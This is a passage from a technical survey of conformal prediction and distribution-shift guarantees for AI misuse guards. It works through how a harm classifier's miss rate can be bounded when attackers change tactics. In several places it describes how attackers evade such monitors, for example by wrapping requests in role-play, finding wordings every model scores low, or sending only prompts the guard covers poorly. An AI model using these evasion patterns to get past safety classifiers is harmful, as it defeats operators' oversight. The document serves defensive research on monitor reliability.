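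Conformal prediction can provide a guarantee if the operator has first-order calibration data, meaning inputs whose true label distributions are known. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) predict the whole label distribution and measure the distance between the predicted and true distributions for each calibration input. They use the usual conformal rank rule to choose a cutoff from these distances. The credal set for a new input contains every distribution whose distance from the prediction is within the cutoff. If the calibration inputs and the new one are exchangeable, this set contains the new input's true label distribution with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, for a chosen error rate $\varepsilon$.

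With two labels and total variation distance, this gives an interval around the classifier's estimate. Suppose an operator has 99 prompts with known label distributions and chooses $\varepsilon = 10\%$. If the cutoff, which is the 90th smallest error, is 15 percentage points, a prompt with an estimate of 10% gets the interval from 0% to 25%, and one with an estimate of 60% gets 45% to 75%. Apart from truncation at 0% and 100%, every interval has the same width, so the width cannot be used to detect unfamiliar prompts. A second version scores each distribution by its likelihood under a learned second-order distribution, which lets the width vary. Its guarantee holds even if the second-order distribution is poor, for the same reason that ordinary conformal prediction keeps its guarantee with poor scores.

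Javanmardi and colleagues tested both versions on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that 100 people each labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. With 500 pairs for calibration and 500 for testing, average validity over ten random splits met or exceeded the target. But 100 votes only approximate the underlying distribution, so strictly the guarantee applies to the distribution of votes. To extend it to the true distribution, the operator has to bound how much sampling noise can change the distances and widen the set accordingly. The paper leaves open how to choose that bound in practice. In simulations that replaced each distribution with the result of 1, 5, 10 or 100 draws from it, the sets still covered the true distribution at the target rate in almost all cases, but they were wider with fewer draws.

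A larger gap remains for misuse. Annotators can only guess at senders' intentions, so an interval could be valid for the annotators' votes and still be wrong about what the senders intended.

### Second-order distributions learned from ordinary labels

An operator could instead train a classifier to output a second-order distribution, such as a Beta distribution over the probability of harm, and cut off its tails to get an interval. Evidential deep learning, a popular family of methods, learns such a distribution with a single network and ordinary labels. There are strong theoretical reasons to distrust the width of the resulting interval.

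Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, study methods that train the network to output a distribution $Q$ with a low average loss,

$$L_2(Q, y) = E_{\theta \sim Q}\big[L_1(\theta, y)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is a candidate probability, $y$ is the observed label and $L_1$ is a standard loss for probabilities, such as log loss. These losses are convex, so by Jensen's inequality the loss at the average of $Q$ is never higher than the average loss over $Q$. Spreading $Q$ out therefore cannot help and usually hurts, and training favours a distribution concentrated on one value. If 1 of 10 copies of a prompt is harmful, the loss is lowest when $Q$ puts all its weight on 10%. The same happens if 1,000 of 10,000 are harmful, although the second estimate deserves far more confidence.

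Many methods add a penalty that keeps $Q$ close to a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that a weak enough penalty still leaves complete certainty at every sample size, whereas a strong enough one keeps $Q$ spread out even with unlimited data. Their theorems do not rule out every intermediate value, but in their simulations the spread of $Q$ depended heavily on the penalty weight. They measured spread on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (a uniform distribution). Although the evidence was equally strong each time, the spread after 1,000 tosses of a fair coin was 0 with a weight of 0.00001, 4.9 with a weight of 0.1, 6.4 with a weight of 1 and 8.2 with a weight of 10.

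A different loss is unlikely to solve this. Ordinary probabilities have proper scoring rules, which are losses that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probability. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, generalise the earlier result and conclude that no loss seems to give the same incentive to report second-order distributions honestly. Bayesian methods avoid this particular problem by updating a prior distribution with data, but their intervals then depend on the prior and, for large networks, also on the approximations that make the calculation feasible.

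*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference for judging whether a second-order distribution has the right width: the spread of predictions that would result from retraining an ordinary classifier on many fresh samples of the same size. The paper examines the averaged loss above and a variant that first averages $Q$ into one probability and then computes the loss. With two labels, the variant depends only on the mean of $Q$. Beta(2, 18) and Beta(20, 180) both have a mean of 10%, so training on this variant cannot distinguish them. Their 95th percentiles are about 23% and 14%. If the operator used these as the upper ends of credal intervals, the Bernoulli prediction set at $\lambda = 0.9$ would include the label "harmful" 56% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second.

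Jürgens and colleagues confirmed these problems in a simulated two-label task. When they trained the variant 40 times on the same 1,000 examples from different starting points, the Beta parameters differed widely between runs. With the averaged loss, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, so the distributions kept narrowing. A penalty stabilised training, but they show that it acts as an "uncertainty budget" that its weight fixes in advance. The resulting intervals still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no training data.

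These methods may still rank inputs usefully. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only that they get higher uncertainty than familiar ones. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) likewise interpret evidential methods as detectors of unfamiliar data. They build on earlier findings that the epistemic uncertainty these methods report does not vanish even with infinite data. Conformal calibration requires only a ranking from a score, while a Bernoulli prediction set without calibration requires the numerical values to be correct.

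### What ordinary labels can reveal about validity

Deriving intervals for the probability of harm from ordinary labels does not avoid these problems if the guarantee must hold for every distribution. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that such intervals must be wide. Suppose every prompt is different and has a 10% probability of being harmful. The data would look exactly the same if someone had fixed each prompt's label in advance by rolling a ten-sided die. In that second case, each prompt's true probability of harm is 0% or 100%, and a valid interval has to contain it. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the data, so in both of them the intervals must cover the label itself at the rate guaranteed for the probability.

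In this example, Barber's formula implies that 90% intervals must be at least 50 percentage points long on average, however many labelled prompts the operator has. If every prompt has a 50% probability of harm, the minimum is 90 points. The bound is much lower if most prompts are almost certainly benign or almost certainly harmful, but then the operator needs intervals less. The theorem assumes that no single input has a positive probability of recurring, which is nearly true of long prompts. To avoid the bound, the operator needs either an assumption, such as that similar prompts have similar probabilities of harm, or first-order data.

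An operator can still detect some invalid credal sets using ordinary labels. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) introduced the first test, and *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) improved it. Both tests search for a mixture of the ensemble's predictions that is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. If the credal sets are valid, such a mixture must exist, because the true probabilities are calibrated. The newer test lets the mixture vary from input to input and trains a small network to find it. If even the best mixture is clearly miscalibrated, the operator can reject the hypothesis that the credal sets are valid.

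Passing the test shows much less than failing it. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a classifier that always predicts 1% is perfectly calibrated. A guard whose intervals all contain 1% would therefore satisfy the test's hypothesis, even if half of its intervals excluded the true probabilities. The result can also depend on the error measure. Jürgens and colleagues tested ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-100, an image task with 100 classes. For both network designs they tried, they rejected calibration with one error measure but not with another.

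### Sets that are valid only sometimes, or perhaps not at all

Javanmardi and colleagues distinguish three cases. If every credal set is valid, the Bernoulli prediction set with $\lambda = 1-\alpha$ has conditional coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ at every input. It is also the smallest set, on average over its random draws, that guarantees this coverage for every distribution in the credal set. They could demonstrate this case only with simulated data.

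In the second case, the sets are valid for a share $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs. The operator uses the same $\lambda$, and the result is

$$P_X\Big(P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X\big) \ge 1-\alpha\Big) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The inner probability is coverage at one input, and the outer probability is the share of inputs where that coverage is high enough. The proof takes one step, because the linear program ensures sufficient coverage wherever the credal set is valid. The operator does not know which inputs are the exceptions.

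Conformalized credal sets can supply the required $\varepsilon$, but the resulting prediction sets may be very conservative. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image task for which many people labelled each test image, credal sets with 90% validity produced prediction sets averaging 6.55 labels. Coverage reached 90% on 97% of images, more than the guaranteed 90% of images, because an invalid credal set can still produce a good enough prediction set. With 70% validity, the average fell to 1.18 labels, and coverage reached 90% on 84% of images.

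The paper's only two-label task used 310 magnetic resonance images that radiologists had judged for quality. The average set size was 1.80 labels at each of the validity levels 90%, 80% and 70%. Since 1.8 is the largest size that the linear program returns for two labels at $\lambda = 0.9$, nearly every interval must have contained 50%. The predictions therefore gave no information about the individual images.

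In the third case, the operator knows nothing about validity and calibrates $\lambda$ with conformal risk control. The loss for a calibration input is 1 if its coverage falls below $1-\alpha$, and 0 otherwise. With two labels, raising $\lambda$ never lowers either inclusion probability, so the loss never increases with $\lambda$, as conformal risk control requires. For $n$ calibration inputs and a tolerance $\beta$, the operator picks the lowest $\lambda$ at which at least $\lceil (1-\beta)(n+1) \rceil$ of the inputs have coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. With 99 inputs and $\beta = 10\%$, at least 90 must reach this target. A new exchangeable input then has conditional coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\beta$, averaged over both calibration sets and new inputs.

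The operator needs first-order calibration data to compute this loss, because the coverage at each calibration input, $b_B(1-p) + b_H\,p$, depends on the true $p$. Javanmardi and colleagues suggest that tens to a few hundred inputs with label distributions often suffice, since only the calibration step uses them. They also tried treating each single label as if it were the full distribution. On CIFAR-10, 52% of images then reached 90% coverage, the same as without calibration. Calibrating with the actual label distributions raised that share to 90% and the average set size from 1.09 labels to 1.45.

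On the magnetic resonance dataset, first-order calibration raised the share of images that reached the target coverage from 33% to 94%, but the prediction sets contained an average of 1.93 of the two possible labels. Including each label at random with 90% probability would have reached the target on every image with an average of only 1.8 labels per set. The dataset is tiny, with about 31 calibration images, so this is weak evidence about guards in general. It does show that the guarantee alone doesn't mean a classifier is useful, even when the guarantee applies to individual inputs.

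Credal sets also did not make the calibrated prediction sets smaller. With the full credal sets, the average sizes were 1.45 on CIFAR-10, 2.40 on ChaosNLI and 1.93 on the magnetic resonance images. Averaging each ensemble into one distribution and applying adaptive prediction sets, calibrated with the same first-order data, gave 1.40, 2.39 and 1.93. Before calibration, however, shrinking a credal set never increases the expected size of the prediction set, a property the averaged version lacks. In a three-label example from the paper, a smaller credal set reduced the expected size from 2.49 to 2.28 labels, while the size based on the average rose from 2 to 2.23.

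### From single prompts to average coverage

A guarantee for most individual prompts implies one for marginal coverage, which averages conditional coverage over all inputs. In the second case, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ on a share of at least $1-\varepsilon$, and on the rest it cannot be below zero. Therefore

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge (1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha) + \varepsilon \cdot 0 = (1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha).$$

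The same argument works for the third case, with $\beta$ in place of $\varepsilon$. If both levels are 90%, the guaranteed average coverage is 81%, and if both are 95%, it is about 90%. To guarantee 95%, an operator would need to set both levels to about 97.5%. The bound is pessimistic because coverage rarely falls to zero wherever a set is invalid. On CIFAR-10, first-order calibration with both levels at 90% produced marginal coverage of 98%.

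Under distribution shift, the relevant $\varepsilon$ is the share of invalid sets in deployment. Suppose a guard's intervals are valid for 95% of English prompts and 45% of prompts in another language. If the second language accounts for 10% of calibration traffic, overall validity is 90%, and with $\alpha = 10\%$ the marginal bound is 81%. If its share grows to half in deployment, validity falls to 70% and the bound to 63%, although no interval has become less accurate. Attackers who found the prompts with invalid intervals and sent only those would reduce the bound to zero. The operator could not determine the new validity rate from the intervals. The calibrated $\lambda$ from the third case has the same weakness, as Javanmardi and colleagues saw when they corrupted the test images.

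Credal sets that were valid for every input would remain valid under any such change in the mix of prompts. They would fail if a prompt's probability of harm moved outside its set. If a wave of attacks raised the example prompt's probability of harm from 10% to 55%, outside its interval of 3% to 20%, coverage at that prompt would fall from 95% to 72.5%.

An operator with only ordinary labels can calibrate average coverage directly, without a guarantee for each prompt. Javanmardi and colleagues define the loss as the probability that the random set omits the observed label. Conformal risk control then guarantees marginal coverage of $1-\beta$ whether or not any credal set is valid. On CIFAR-10, average coverage was 90%, but only 34% of images individually reached 90%. For misuse, the operator can calibrate on harmful prompts alone, where the loss is $1-b_H$, the probability that the set omits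 the label "harmful". This bounds the miss rate of a guard that stops every prompt whose set contains that label.

This guarantee requires exchangeability. Suppose calibration on harmful prompts gives $\lambda = 0.98$. An attack whose interval ends at 40% then gets the label "harmful" 95% of the time. If attackers find a new wording that every ensemble member scores at 2% or less, attacks with that wording never get the label at the same $\lambda$, and all of them get through.

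## What can be proved when the shift is known or bounded

An operator who knows how attacks have changed, or at least by how much, can often still prove a limit on the miss rate. This requires a lower threshold, which blocks more benign prompts, and how many more depends heavily on what the operator knows.

Suppose that 80% of the harmful prompts in a calibration set are plain requests and 20% are role-play, in which the sender wraps the request in a fictional scene. The guard misses 2% of the plain ones and 17% of the role-play ones, so its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%. Attackers then notice that role-play works better and use it more, so harmful prompts in deployment are 30% plain and 70% role-play. The guard still misses the same share of each style, but its overall miss rate rises to 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 17% = 12.5%.

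To compare the downsides of different remedies, suppose also that the harm scores for each type of prompt follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the average plain attack scores four standard deviations above the average benign prompt. Given the two miss rates, the average role-play attack then scores 2.9 standard deviations above the benign average. At the original threshold, the guard stops 2.6% of benign prompts.

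### Weighting by known density ratios

A density ratio is how likely an input is in deployment divided by how likely it is in calibration. Among harmful prompts, it is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for the plain style and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for role-play. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses such ratios to weight the calibration examples. The method assumes covariate shift, so harmful prompts of each style in deployment must resemble those of the same style in the calibration set.

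The ordinary rank argument works because each of the $n+1$ examples is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, if someone shuffled the new prompt in with the calibration prompts, any given role-play prompt would be 3.5/0.375, or about nine, times as likely to be the new one as any given plain prompt. In general, the probability is proportional to the density ratio $w$, so calibration example $i$ gets the weight

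$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)},$$

where $x$ is the new prompt. The new prompt's own share of the weight is $w(x)$ divided by the same sum. The operator doesn't know its true score, so the method counts that share as a miss. If misses make up at most 5% of the total weight, the new prompt is a miss with probability at most 5%. The guarantee is as exact as the one without a shift, and it again holds for any score.

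With 500 harmful calibration prompts, the original threshold misses 8 plain and 17 role-play prompts on average. Their weights add up to 8 × 0.375 + 17 × 3.5 = 62.5 out of 500, or 12.5%, which is the true miss rate in deployment. To bring the miss rate back to 5%, the operator has to lower the threshold until it misses, for example, only one plain and six role-play prompts. The guard then stops about 7.8% of benign prompts, three times as many as before.

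The method also handles very unfamiliar prompts sensibly if their ratios are known. With 500 calibration prompts and a 5% error target, any prompt with a ratio above about 26 gets the label "harmful" regardless of its score, because its share of the total weight exceeds 5%.

Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a common heuristic for its effective size:

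$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2} = \frac{500^2}{400 \times 0.375^2 + 100 \times 3.5^2} \approx 195.$$

The 100 role-play prompts now carry 70% of the weight, so the threshold depends mostly on them. The guarantee still holds on average over calibration sets, but the miss rate varies more from one calibration set to another. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) derives bounds on this variation. For the example, its variance formula gives the miss rate a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 without weights.

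A very large ratio reduces precision less if few deployment inputs have it. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% to 1% of the population and has a ratio of about 21. A bound based on the largest ratio would in effect divide the size of the calibration set by 21. But the subgroup is much smaller than the 5% error allowance, and the average ratio over the 5% of deployment inputs with the highest ratios is only 5.2. Pournaderi shows that this average mostly determines the loss of precision. This doesn't help with role-play attacks, because they make up most of the harmful prompts.

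Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by sampling test examples with known weights. Across 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered the true value 82.2% of the time, and weighted intervals covered it 90.8% of the time.

### The cost of estimated ratios

Operators rarely know the ratios. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, prove that using estimates $\hat w$ instead of the true ratios $w$ lowers the guaranteed coverage by at most

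$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,E\,\big|\hat w(X) - w(X)\big|,$$

where the average is over the calibration distribution. If the estimates are scaled to average 1, this equals the total variation distance between the deployment mix that the operator assumes and the real one. An operator who assumed 50% role-play instead of 70% would use weights of 0.625 and 2.5. The bound then allows a loss of 20 percentage points, so the miss rate could be as high as 25%. With the bell curves, it would be only 6.7%. The bound is much higher because it has to hold for any score.

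The usual way to estimate ratios is to train another classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs, which requires no labels for harmfulness. As Ai and Ren (2024) explain in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, this classifier's odds that an input came from deployment are proportional to the density ratio, and the constant factor cancels in the weights. Under pure covariate shift, an operator could also apply ratios estimated from all traffic to the harmful prompts, because the ratios within the harmful class differ only by another constant factor.

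The role-play example shows how easily that assumption can fail. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful both before and after the shift, and 10% of benign prompts are role-play, mostly from people writing fiction. When attackers switch styles, role-play rises only from 10.1% to 10.6% of all traffic. The estimated ratios would be about 1.05 for role-play and 0.99 for plain prompts, and the reweighted calibration set would give an estimated miss rate of 5.1% when the true rate is 12.5%. A role-play prompt used to have a 2% chance of being harmful and now has a 6.6% chance, but the operator cannot detect this change from unlabelled traffic. To check the weights, the operator would need a labelled sample of recent attacks. A small sample might be enough, since the only unknown here is the share of attacks that use role-play.

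### Bounding the total variation distance

Suppose the operator doesn't know what has changed but knows an upper bound on the size of the change. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0.5 for the two attack mixes, because the share of role-play rises by 50 percentage points. The classifier missing a prompt is one such event, so the miss rate can rise by at most 50 points, from 5% to 55%.

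Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that makes no assumption about the data:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i \, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i).$$

$Z$ is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new one, and $Z^i$ is that sequence with the new example and example $i$ swapped. The operator fixes the weights before looking at the data, and $\tilde w_i$ is the weight of example $i$ divided by one plus the sum of all weights. In the role-play example, every swap distance is 0.5, so the bound on the miss rate is again 55%. Barber and colleagues also give a simpler bound for independent examples, which needs only the distance between two single examples. It is looser and would allow a miss rate of 80%.

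Fixed weights can help if recent examples are closer to deployment than old ones. Suppose the operator adds 100 recent attacks, which match deployment exactly, to the 500 old ones. With equal weights, the bound on the miss rate is about 47%. Giving each old attack a weight of 0.1 lowers the bound to about 22%. Giving the old attacks no weight lowers it to 5%, but the operator is then relying on only 100 prompts. Unlike weights based on density ratios, fixed weights preserve the full coverage guarantee if the data turn out to be exchangeable.

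The bound is also tighter when the operator can measure the distance between scores instead of prompts. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows that coverage changes by at most the total variation distance between the two score distributions. With the bell curves, this distance is 0.21, which reduces the maximum miss rate to 26%. That is still twice the true rate, and measuring the distance requires labelled attacks from deployment.

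Total variation is too coarse for small error targets. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), which is about monitoring systems' predicted trajectories, shows that if coverage is $\beta$ before the shift, the best guarantee at distance $\epsilon$ is $\max(0, \beta - \epsilon)$. To guarantee 95% coverage after the shift, coverage before the shift must therefore be 95% plus the distance, which is possible only if the distance is at most 5 percentage points. An increase in role-play from 20% to 25% of attacks would already reach that limit, so coverage before the shift would have to be 100% and the operator would have to block everything.

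### Capping the density ratio

A cap on the density ratio is far more useful. Suppose that no kind of harmful prompt becomes more than $r$ times as common among attacks as it was in calibration. Writing $P$ for the calibration distribution and $Q$ for the deployment distribution of harmful prompts,

$$Q(\text{miss}) = E_P\big[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{miss}\}\big] \le r \, P(\text{miss}).$$

With a cap of 3.5, the operator can restore the 5% guarantee by calibrating at 5%/3.5 = 1.43%. This allows 6 misses among 500 harmful calibration prompts, compared with 24 without shift. Pournaderi describes a high-confidence version by Park and colleagues that combines the same cap with the exact binomial bound. At 90% confidence, it allows 3 misses.

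In the bell-curve example, calibrating at 1.43% produces a true deployment miss rate of 4.1% and stops 9.4% of benign prompts. Using exact weights stops only slightly fewer, 7.8%, but requires the operator to know which style has become more common. The threshold calibrated at 1.43% would also work if attackers switched to another language or to longer prompts, provided that no kind of attack grew more than 3.5-fold.

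The weakness is that the cap has to hold for every kind of attack. An attack absent from the calibration distribution has an infinite ratio, so no cap covers it. An operator can label recent attacks to test whether known styles have stayed within the cap, but cannot test unknown styles this way.

Partial knowledge can narrow the range of possible ratios. If the operator is sure that role-play makes up 60% to 80% of attacks, the ratio for role-play is between 3 and 4, and the ratio for plain attacks is between 0.25 and 0.5. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) provides a method that guarantees marginal coverage for every joint shift whose ratio stays between given bounds.

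### Robust sets over divergence balls

A cap limits the largest ratio, whereas many robust methods limit an average. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, consider every distribution $Q$ whose f-divergence from the calibration distribution is at most $\rho$:

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = E_P\left[f\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right] \le \rho.$$

The convex function $f$ determines how heavily the divergence weights large ratios. Taking $f(t) = \tfrac12(t-1)^2$ gives a chi-square divergence, and $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

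The set of all such distributions is called a ball. Cauchois and colleagues show that finding the worst distribution in the ball requires considering only two outcomes, a hit and a miss. An ordinary conformal threshold therefore provides the guarantee if it is set at a stricter level. If the miss rate in calibration is $p$, the chi-square ball allows a deployment miss rate of up to $p + \sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}$. The smallest chi-square ball that contains the change in attack styles has a radius of 0.78. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% throughout this ball, the operator must calibrate to a miss rate of 0.15%, which requires more than 660 harmful prompts even if the guard misses none of them.

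The table below applies each type of knowledge to the same shift. The third column shows the largest factor by which attacks that score below the threshold could become more common without pushing the miss rate above 5%. The figures assume unlimited calibration data and the bell curves.

| What the operator knows | Miss rate needed in calibration | Growth of missed attacks that 5% tolerates | Benign prompts stopped |
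|---|---|---|---|
| There is no shift | 5% | 1× | 2.6% |
| The exact ratios | 1.8% | 2.8× | 7.8% |
| A ratio cap of 3.5 | 1.43% | 3.5× | 9.4% |
| A chi-square ball of radius 0.78 | 0.15% | 33× | 33% |
| A KL ball of radius 0.58 | about 1 in 6 million | 300,000× | 97% |
| A total variation distance of 0.5 | 0% | unlimited | 100% |

Every row describes the same change in attackers' behaviour. The results differ because each description also allows other, much worse changes. The KL ball, for example, includes distributions in which an attack that used to be one in six million makes up 5% of all attacks. For rare failures, the operator should therefore try to establish a limit on how fast any kind of attack can grow before using an average measure of the shift.

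The radii in the table measure the shift in prompt styles. Cauchois and colleagues need a bound only on the shift in scores, which cannot be larger and may be much smaller, but the operator has to predict how future attacks will score. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate a plausible radius from existing data, which they call "still heuristic". If the radius is smaller than the actual shift, the guarantee no longer applies at the stated level.

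Ai and Ren's method is less conservative. They reweight for the shift in inputs, which they estimate from unlabelled data, and use a ball only for changes in the label given the input. The same idea applies to attack styles. Suppose the operator knows the new style mix, and scores within each style may drift by a chi-square divergence of at most 0.005. The operator must then aim for a weighted miss rate of 3.2% instead of 5%, and the guard stops about 11% of benign prompts. With a single ball around the entire shift, it would stop more than 33%. Ai and Ren prove that errors in the estimated weights reduce coverage, much as Lei and Candès found. The radius for the remaining shift is still an assumption that unlabelled data cannot test.

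### Guarantees for a chosen class of shifts

The operator can also handle an unknown mix without estimating any ratios, by making the guarantee hold for every mix of the groups it can identify. In the example, Mondrian conformal prediction does this by setting a separate threshold for each style. The thresholds allow 19 misses among the 400 plain prompts and 4 among the 100 role-play prompts. The expected miss rate is then at most 5% within each style, so it is at most 5% overall whether role-play makes up 20%, 70% or all of the attacks.

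Separate thresholds may even stop fewer benign prompts than the original threshold. With the bell curves, they stop 0.9% of plain benign prompts and 10.5% of benign role-play prompts, if benign scores don't depend on style, so people who write fiction are stopped much more often than others. If 10% of benign prompts are role-play, separate thresholds stop 1.9% of all benign prompts, compared with 2.6% for the original threshold and 7.8% with weights.

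Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, generalise this from separate groups to a class of functions. The operator chooses features of the input, such as its style, language and length. The method then fits a threshold that varies with these features, using a form of quantile regression that includes the new input. For every non-negative function $f$ that is a weighted sum of the features, the result satisfies

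$$E\Big[f(X)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\Big] \ge 0.$$

If $f$ is a density ratio, this inequality means that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ after the corresponding shift. One threshold function therefore gives this guarantee for every shift in the class. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends such guarantees to groups that overlap, have partial membership, or depend on both inputs and labels. Groups that depend on both matter for misuse because an operator wants separate guarantees for harmful prompts in each language or style.

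Richer classes need more data, because each additional group must contain enough harmful calibration prompts to set its own threshold. An operator can check whether a prompt belongs to a group, since the features are functions of the prompt. The guarantee also assumes that attacks within each group have stayed the same, which is harder to check. A new kind of role-play that the guard misses half the time would break the guarantee, even though the group's definition hadn't changed.

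### Extensions to conformal risk control

Most of these results carry over to losses other than missing a single prompt. Suppose the 2% and 17% are the average shares of harmful actions that a guard misses in an AI agent's plain and role-play sessions. With known ratios, the operator replaces the average loss in conformal risk control with a weighted one and requires

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,L_i(\lambda) + w(x)\,B}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha,$$

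where $B$ is the largest possible loss. A ratio cap works without any change to its proof, because multiplying a non-negative loss by a ratio of at most 3.5 can raise its average at most 3.5-fold. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the swap bound of Barber and colleagues in the same way, with the possible increase multiplied by the range of the loss. For guarantees with high confidence, Pournaderi describes a procedure by Almeida and colleagues that puts weighted losses into *Learn then Test*. Each of these extensions inherits the assumptions and the problems of the coverage version.

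Operators may also want a guarantee that the system remains useful. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that must answer at least a given share of shifted traffic automatically while keeping the error rate among those answers below a limit. For a guard, this would mean limiting both wrong automatic decisions and the share of prompts sent to reviewers. The paper proves that if the operator knows only a cap on the density ratio, no amount of data is enough in general to certify that the system meets both requirements. Certification becomes possible if the operator knows the ratios or can assume that they are constant within each of a fixed set of groups.

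Even then, far fewer settings pass when the ratios have to be estimated. Of 1,024 simulated settings, 583 passed the certificate with exact ratios and 8 passed with estimated ratios. The guarantees held in every setting that passed. In a test on real data, with a system calibrated on questions about Wikipedia articles and applied to questions about news articles, the method certified nothing.

### Bounds from unlabelled deployment data

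Correia and Louizos try to bound the loss of coverage using unlabelled deployment inputs. A guard can compute the conformal score of each possible label for a prompt, and the true label's score must be one of them. The unknown distribution of true-label scores therefore lies between two extremes, one made by taking the lowest score for every prompt and the other by taking the highest. The method compares both extremes with the calibration scores using optimal transport, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

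This gives a valid bound without assuming covariate or label shift, but it can be extremely loose for a guard with two labels. Suppose a guard is always right and gives every prompt a harm score below 0.1 or above 0.9. Even with no shift, the tighter of the paper's two formulas gives a bound of 50 percentage points, because the unlabelled data are consistent with every prediction being wrong. The bound applies to the coverage gap averaged over all possible targets, which can never exceed 50 points, so it is uninformative for the kind of confident classifier an operator would want.

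Averaging over targets is also a problem, because the average gap can differ from the gap at the target an operator uses. In the role-play example, the average gap is 14 percentage points, while the gap at the 5% target is 7.5. Correia and Louizos also derive bounds for a single target, but use the average to learn weights for the calibration examples. They also propose tighter alternatives to the two extremes, based on random labels and on labels drawn from the model's own predictions. In their experiments, the true scores usually lay between these alternatives, but this is not guaranteed, and an operator without labels could not tell when the scores fell outside them.

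Pseudo-calibration uses the classifier's own predictions as labels for deployment inputs, then calibrates on them as usual. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, prove that coverage is then at least

$$1 - \alpha - L_r(f, P) - L_\gamma\,\rho_{\text{mix}}.$$

The term $L_r(f,P)$ is the classifier's average loss on the original data, where an error counts in full and a low-confidence correct answer counts in part. The last term is the distance inputs have moved within each class, $\rho_{\text{mix}}$, times the maximum rate at which the classifier's margin can change, $L_\gamma$. The theorem assumes that class proportions have not changed and that movement within each class is bounded.

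An operator can estimate the loss on old labelled data and bound $L_\gamma$ by examining the classifier. The distance, however, has to come from prior knowledge. Siahkali and colleagues have in mind changes in sensors, where physics may limit how far an image can move, but no similar law limits how far an attacker can rewrite a prompt.

With the simplest form of pseudo-calibration, coverage also cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy, because the score that the paper uses produces prediction sets with at most one label, apart from ties. For a 95% target, the average set contains about 0.95 labels however severe the shift is, so the sets cannot grow as uncertainty increases.

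The same problem would affect a guard calibrated only on prompts it already flags as harmful. At the original threshold, it misses 12.5% of attacks, and none of these would be in its pseudo-labelled calibration set. A new threshold that missed 5% of the prompts in that set would be higher than the old one. If the set contained no false alarms, the overall miss rate would be 12.5% + 5% × 87.5%, or about 16.9%.

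Siahkali and colleagues propose two improvements. The first adds slack to the threshold, which produces larger sets and a better coverage bound. The second replaces predictions with random labels on inputs where the classifier is uncertain, which also raises the threshold so that it is less often too low. They prove that the second change never reduces coverage compared with simple pseudo-calibration, but it does not ensure that coverage reaches the target. It also offers little protection against an attack that the guard confidently classifies as benign.

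### Guarantees for a region of inputs

All the guarantees so far bound an average over a distribution. A region guarantee instead covers every input in a specified region, so it holds for any input an attacker chooses from that region.

Adversarially robust conformal prediction assumes that the attacker starts with a prompt from the calibration distribution and may change it within limits, for example by replacing a few words. The method finds how much any permitted change could affect the score and relaxes the threshold by that amount. If the original prompt would have been covered, the altered one is covered too, so the miss rate stays at 5% or below.

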